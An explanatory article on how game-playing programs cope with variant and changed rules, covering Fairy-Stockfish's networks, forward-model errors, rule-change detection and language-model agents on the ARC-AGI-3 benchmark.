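| Standard chess | Multi-variant Stockfish | −109 | ±10 |
| Atomic | Multi-variant Stockfish | −268 | ±17 |
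| Horde | Multi-variant Stockfish | −133 | ±16 |
| Three-check (the third check wins) | Multi-variant Stockfish | +278 | ±20 |
| Makruk (Thai chess) | Makruk-Stockfish | +230 | ±17 |
| Xiangqi (Chinese chess) | Elephant Eye 3.31 | +100 | Under 100 games |
| Shogi | Gikou 2 D9 | 0 | Under 100 games |
| Minishogi | Crazywa | +400 | Under 100 games |
| Capablanca chess, ten-by-eight board | Sjaak II | +700 | Under 100 games |

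The last four rows are rough estimates. With 100 games and few draws, the margin of error would be about 70 points near an even score and larger for a lopsided one, so the lead in Xiangqi might be small.

In standard chess, the general code makes Fairy-Stockfish less than half as fast, and the project attributes a loss of more than 100 points to this slowdown. The deficit in Atomic is much larger, so the evaluation or the search probably suits that game less well. The project reports that Fairy-Stockfish with networks now surpasses every other engine in all the Lichess variants. If that includes the version of multi-variant Stockfish in the table, the network must add at least about 268 points in Atomic and 133 in Horde.

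These comparisons may slightly favour the network even though the search is shared. When Lichess moved standard chess to NNUE in 2021, it based its version with hand-built evaluation on an older Stockfish, because later changes to the search had helped the network and weakened play without it. Lichess also kept an engine with hand-built evaluation for its variants at that time.

### How standard Stockfish changed over

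Stockfish's developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020. They had tested and tuned their hand-built evaluation for years, but the first NNUE network beat it by 93 Elo points (±2) in 60,000 fast games. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, the network led by 89 points.

For a while the engine used both. The wiki article *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change later that month that kept the network for positions with fairly even material and used the faster hand-built evaluation elsewhere, which added about 20 points. By 2023 the hand-built evaluation contributed only about 2 points but made up about a quarter of the code, according to the developers' explanation reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The engine still used it only in positions that a large material lead had nearly decided. According to Stockfish's documentation, it was by then about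 250 points weaker than the network, which means an expected score of 19 percent against the network.

The documentation dates the removal of the hand-built evaluation to August 2023, but *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) shows that the change was timestamped 11 July. A follow-up change on 13 July cleaned up the leftover code. Stockfish 16 came out on 30 June, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, so it still contained the hand-built evaluation. Stockfish 16.1, from February 2024, was the first release without it. It used a second, smaller network for positions that were easily decided, but Stockfish 19 dropped that network.

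The lead grew from about 90 points to 250 because the developers kept improving the network after they had frozen the hand-built evaluation. They trained Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, which they rescored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero. Few variants will ever attract that much work, so the gap in standard chess is a poor guide to how much a volunteer's first network would gain in another variant. The gain could also be larger, as in shogi, where the hand-built evaluation had probably been tuned much less than the one for standard chess.

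Stockfish's developers could delete their hand-built evaluation because the rules of chess don't change, so every improvement to the network stays useful. Fairy-Stockfish still needs a hand-built evaluation for each new variant file. Its browser version can play the variants for which Tomašev and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks. In 2025 the grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote a guide to running games of these variants between two copies of the engine. The engine can play a new variant at a respectable level as soon as someone writes its rules. If the variant becomes popular enough for someone to spend days generating games, the hand-built evaluation can supply the first training scores for the network that replaces it.

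## Rule changes that are not announced

Fairy-Stockfish can play a new variant as soon as someone writes the variant's rules into a file. If the game changes and nobody updates the file, the engine keeps searching under the old rules, and its forward model predicts positions that the moves no longer lead to. A good state evaluation can't prevent the resulting mistakes, because the search applies it to the wrong positions.

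### A good evaluation with a wrong forward model

Suppose a track has squares numbered from 0 to 6, with a pit on square 5 and the goal on square 6. A piece on square 3 can step forward one square or jump forward two. The evaluation gives the pit −10 and scores every other square as minus its distance from the goal. Someone then makes the track slippery, so that every move carries the piece one square farther, and doesn't tell the program.

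| Move | Predicted square | Predicted score | Actual square | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4 | −2 | 5 (pit) | −10 |
| Jump | 5 (pit) | −10 | 6 (goal) | 0 |

The program steps into the pit, although a jump would have won. Its evaluation scores every square correctly. A deeper search would lead to the same bad move, because in the old model a jump from square 4 reaches the goal.

To recover, the program has to detect the failed prediction, revise the forward model, and then revise the evaluation if the new rules require it. Detecting the failure is easy here because the model predicted square 4 and the piece landed on square 5. Revising the model is harder because this observation fits several explanations. Every move may now go one square farther, or the step and the jump may have swapped lengths. Only a jump can distinguish these two explanations, since it would cover three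 squares under the first and one square under the second.

The evaluation may also need to change. On a slippery track without the pit, square 5 is one square from the goal, but the shortest move now covers two squares. If overshooting the goal loses, every move from square 5 loses, even though the old evaluation rates that square second best. With a correct model of the new rules, the program can refit its weights to games played under them.

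### Search methods that tolerate errors

Errors in the forward model affect some search methods less than others, even if the agent cannot repair the model. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, tested six agents from the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, in which programs play simple arcade games they have not seen before. An agent receives the positions of the objects and a fast forward model, but no written rules, and must choose an action within 40 milliseconds. Four of the agents had won the 2014 competition or a round of the 2015 one, and the other two were samples supplied with the software.

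The researchers replaced a quarter of all actions with different, random ones in the real game, the forward model, or both. Each agent played each of four games 500 times per condition. The table gives the average win rate.

| Agent and method | No noise | Noise in both | Noise in game only | Noise in model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMCTS: MCTS with rollouts | 82.5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| OLETS: tree search without rollouts | 89.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
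| YBCRIBER: search that prunes actions | 89.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Return42: A* or random walks | 81.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| YOLOBOT: best-first search or MCTS | 72.7 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 64.1 |
| RHGA: evolves sequences of seven actions | 78.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |

When the game had noise but the agents' model of it did not, OLETS lost 49 points, Return42 lost 48 and OLMCTS lost 14. (The paper's text gives 20.5 for OLMCTS, but its tables imply 14.) Much of this loss came from the game itself becoming harder, since most agents still did far worse than without noise when the model had the noise too and was therefore accurate. The difference between the two noisy conditions better measures the harm from the wrong model, and it ranged from 2.5 points for YBCRIBER to 16.7 for Return42.

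MCTS may cope better with noise because it averages many simulated continuations, so its choice depends less on any one sequence of actions working exactly as planned. This is likelier than the two explanations Pérez-Liébana and colleagues give. They suggest that agents with simple evaluations, based on the score and on winning or losing, cope better with noise, but RHGA has the same evaluation as OLMCTS and lost 36 points. They also blame best-first search, which includes A*, a method for finding the shortest path to a target. However, YOLOBOT and Return42 are designed to use best-first search only in games without chance, and all four test games involved chance.

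All six agents did better when only the model was noisy than when only the game was. A plan that allows for accidents still works if none happen, but one that depends on perfect execution can fail after a single slip. When its model may be wrong, an agent may therefore do better by assuming too much randomness than too little.

Errors in the score can be as harmful as errors in the predicted moves. In another test, the forward model reduced each score by 10 percent for every step of lookahead. YBCRIBER's win rate fell from 89 to 56 percent, while OLMCTS's rose slightly to 87 percent. The researchers left altered observations, in which an agent sees the wrong position, for later work.

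### Noticing a change

In a game without chance, one reliable observation that contradicts the forward model shows that the model is wrong. In a game with dice, detecting a rule change can take many observations. Suppose someone changes the dice in Monopoly so that they never show doubles. Fair dice show doubles one time in six, so the chance of seeing none in 17 rolls is (5/6)¹⁷, or about 4.5 percent. An agent would therefore need about 17 rolls before it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. If it watches for many such patterns, some will appear by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

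SAIL-ON, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA began in 2019, studied this problem under the name "novelty". Its evaluators introduced changes partway through a series of games, including new rules in Monopoly and different physics in Angry Birds, in which players launch birds at structures. They counted a detection as correct only if the agent raised an alarm after the change and none before it. They also measured the delay between the change and the alarm.

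Recovery should be measured separately from detection, because an agent can detect a change without being able to respond to it. One measure divides the agent's performance after the change by a baseline agent's performance before it. If the baseline won 80 percent of its games and the agent wins 40 percent just after the change and 60 percent later, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the new rules make the game harder, the ratio may never reach 1, even for a perfect agent.

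A rule that rarely takes effect is especially hard to notice. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this problem in code world models, which programmers often accept once the models correctly predict every move in a sample of random games. The test game had a tiebreak based on the pieces left when play reached a limit. This rule decided only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program whose model lacked the rule scored 40.4 percent against an opponent with the correct model, compared with about 50 percent when both players had correct models. The faulty model was still correct for at least 98 percent of the positions its search visited.

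If a rule affects a share r of random games, the chance that N such games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the cost of playing without the rule gives the expected harm:

harm = cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

Missing the rule lowered the measured score by 0.091, or 9.1 points. If each random game has a 2.5 percent chance of revealing the rule (r = 0.025), ten games miss it 78 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 7.1 points. A hundred games miss it 8 percent of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.7 points. Checking the model on games played by strong players is more efficient, because they reach the positions where such rules matter. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, 2,000 random games revealed no error, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner revealed one.

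### Revising the model

Some changes, such as a change to gravity in Angry Birds, affect only a number in the forward model. Over level ground and without air resistance, a bird launched at speed v and angle θ travels a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the strength of gravity. If the model predicts 40 metres and the bird travels 50, gravity may have fallen to 80 percent of its old value. But a launch about 12 percent faster would produce the same distance. The agent can distinguish the two explanations by the flight time, 2v sin(θ)/g, which grows by 25 percent with weaker gravity and by about 12 percent with a faster launch.

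Other changes require a new rule, and examples alone may not be enough to find it. Aguilar Martín tested language models from the GPT-5.4 family with a written description of the rules that omitted a tiebreak. The models received additional example moves, including some from positions where the tiebreak mattered, but they wrote code only for the rules in the description and did not infer the tiebreak. Adding it to the description worked better than supplying more examples.

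### Hidden rules and the form of the input

In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to discover a rule by trial and error. Their Game of Hidden Rules has a six-by-six board, four buckets at the corners and nine pieces that differ in shape and colour. A hidden rule determines where each piece may go. For example, all square pieces might belong in one bucket. The game accepts or rejects each placement, and the agent loses a point for each rejection.

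If each of the four shapes has its own correct bucket, a player who knows that only shape matters and never repeats a mistake will average 1.5 errors per shape, or six in total. An agent that doesn't know this must also consider colour, position and combinations of them.

The researchers compare two ways of presenting the same board to a neural network:

| | Feature-based input | Object-based input |
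|---|---|---|
| Description of the board | Eight grids, one for each shape and each colour | A list of pieces, each with its colour, shape, column and row |
| An action specifies | A board position and a bucket | A piece and a bucket |
| Possible actions with nine pieces | 36 × 4 = 144 | 9 × 4 = 36 |

The object-based network receives the same code for a square piece wherever it stands. The feature-based network has a separate input for a square piece at each of the 36 positions, and separate actions for each position, so it has more to learn before it can apply a rule about square pieces across the whole board. A rule about particular positions should suit the feature-based network better, because each position already has its own inputs. As with hand-chosen features, the form of the input can make some rule changes easier to learn than others.

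Both networks also receive the six most recent successful moves, but not the rejected ones, which an agent would need in order to adapt within a game. A rejected move leaves the input unchanged, so the network is just as likely to repeat it until training adjusts the weights. If the rule changed during a game, the successful moves in the input would also reflect the old rule.

### Rules written down during play

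In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) have a language model keep such knowledge in writing. Their agent starts with only a list of possible actions. After every five games, the model reviews its play and updates a rulebook, which describes how the game works, and a playbook, which gives strategic advice. During a game, the model uses the rulebook to predict the result of each possible action. It uses both texts to evaluate the position in words, such as "high strategic value".

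The agent uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025. It learns from its written notes and from training that updates the model's weights based on the results of its games. The table compares its success rates with those of the same model given the correct rules but no training. Wang and colleagues report no baseline figure for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares.

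| Game | Untrained model with correct rules (%) | Agent that writes its own rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, 5×5 with three mines | 26 | 54 |
| Frozen Lake, a 6×6 grid with six holes | 79 | 97 |
| Sokoban, 6×6 with one box | – | 84 |

These results do not show that inferred rules are better than correct ones, since only one of the two agents was trained. A comparison within Minesweeper is better evidence of the rulebook's effect. Without a rulebook, the agent hardly improved despite training. With a rulebook it wrote once and never revised, it improved at first and then got worse. It made lasting progress only when it continually revised the rulebook.

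In a further test, Wang and colleagues took a model trained on Frozen Lake, froze its weights and had it play Minesweeper. It could adapt only by revising its two texts, and it succeeded in 47 percent of games. The earlier training had probably improved its general reasoning but could not have taught it the rules of Minesweeper.

People can also check a written rulebook for mistakes. One line in the Minesweeper rulebook describes a won board as having no covered squares left, although the player wins while the mines are still covered. A later line gives the correct condition. A person could correct the wrong line directly, which would be impossible if the rules were recorded only in the network's weights. None of these games changed its rules during play, so the experiments show that the agent can learn unknown rules, but they did not test whether it can abandon old ones.

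### Can AI play a game it has never seen?

Early in 2026, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that AI still lacked a general ability to play new video games. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case against the main methods. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, produces specialised agents that can fail when colours or positions on the screen change. Planning is more general, but it needs a fast and accurate forward model, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models do poorly on unfamiliar games, and their successes in well-known ones often depend on software built for each game.

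Togelius and colleagues proposed testing whether an AI system could beat each of the 100 highest-ranked games on Steam or in Apple's App Store in about the time a person needs, with no earlier training on any of them. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes an agent that needed four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, whereas a typical person works out new game mechanics in under 10 hours. Togelius and colleagues also predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it had not seen before.

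The evidence at the time supported this. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, failed most levels of 118 games. *AI GameStore* (2026) used 100 games based on the App Store and Steam charts. In February 2026, the best models it tested scored less than 10 percent of the human average on most of the games.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests the prediction directly. Its turn-based puzzle games have no written rules and no stated goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number that people took on their first attempt. An agent gets a perfect score if it completes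 every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

In the first months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

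| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 100.00 |

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available and condenses long conversations, while in the standard harness the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Both harnesses work the same way for every game, so these results don't rely on the game-specific software that Togelius and colleagues criticised. They show how much an agent's memory matters. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect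 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these two features, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first level.

GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience of each game. At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That median comes from tests with about 500 members of the public and counts only those who completed the level. Given these scores, the prediction of almost certain failure was wrong, at least for turn-based puzzles. Some models did poorly, with Grok 4.7 scoring 10.05 percent on 21 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82 percent on 7 October.

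Several successful systems explicitly check and revise a model of the game. In the system built by Zeng and colleagues, a language model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against past observations and uses it to plan. In July 2026, the system scored 98.98 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, though it used the stronger model to replay games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, a system in which a proposed rule must reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes any more actions.

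In a separate test where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it started a maze game with a program for navigation. It then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, along with one that compared its predictions with what happened. The GPT-5.4 models, by contrast, failed to infer a missing rule from examples. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, and it could also choose actions that tested its explanations.

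Agents no longer need one of the largest closed models to learn the rules of a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that runs on a single graphics card. Its agents try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected explanations and reusable code. They do not train on the test games. The system's best score, reported on 4 December 2026, was 75.56 percent.

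ARC-AGI-3 is still much narrower than the test that Togelius and colleagues proposed. Its games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and wait while the model reasons. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) cites a result that in fast three-dimensional games, models that reason before acting score much lower if the game keeps running while they reason. To avoid this delay, the model can write a program between attempts that chooses the actions during play. The benchmark also barely tests unlearning. Its agents start without knowing any rules and add them as they meet new mechanics, whereas an agent in a game whose rules change has to discover that a rule it had already confirmed no longer holds.
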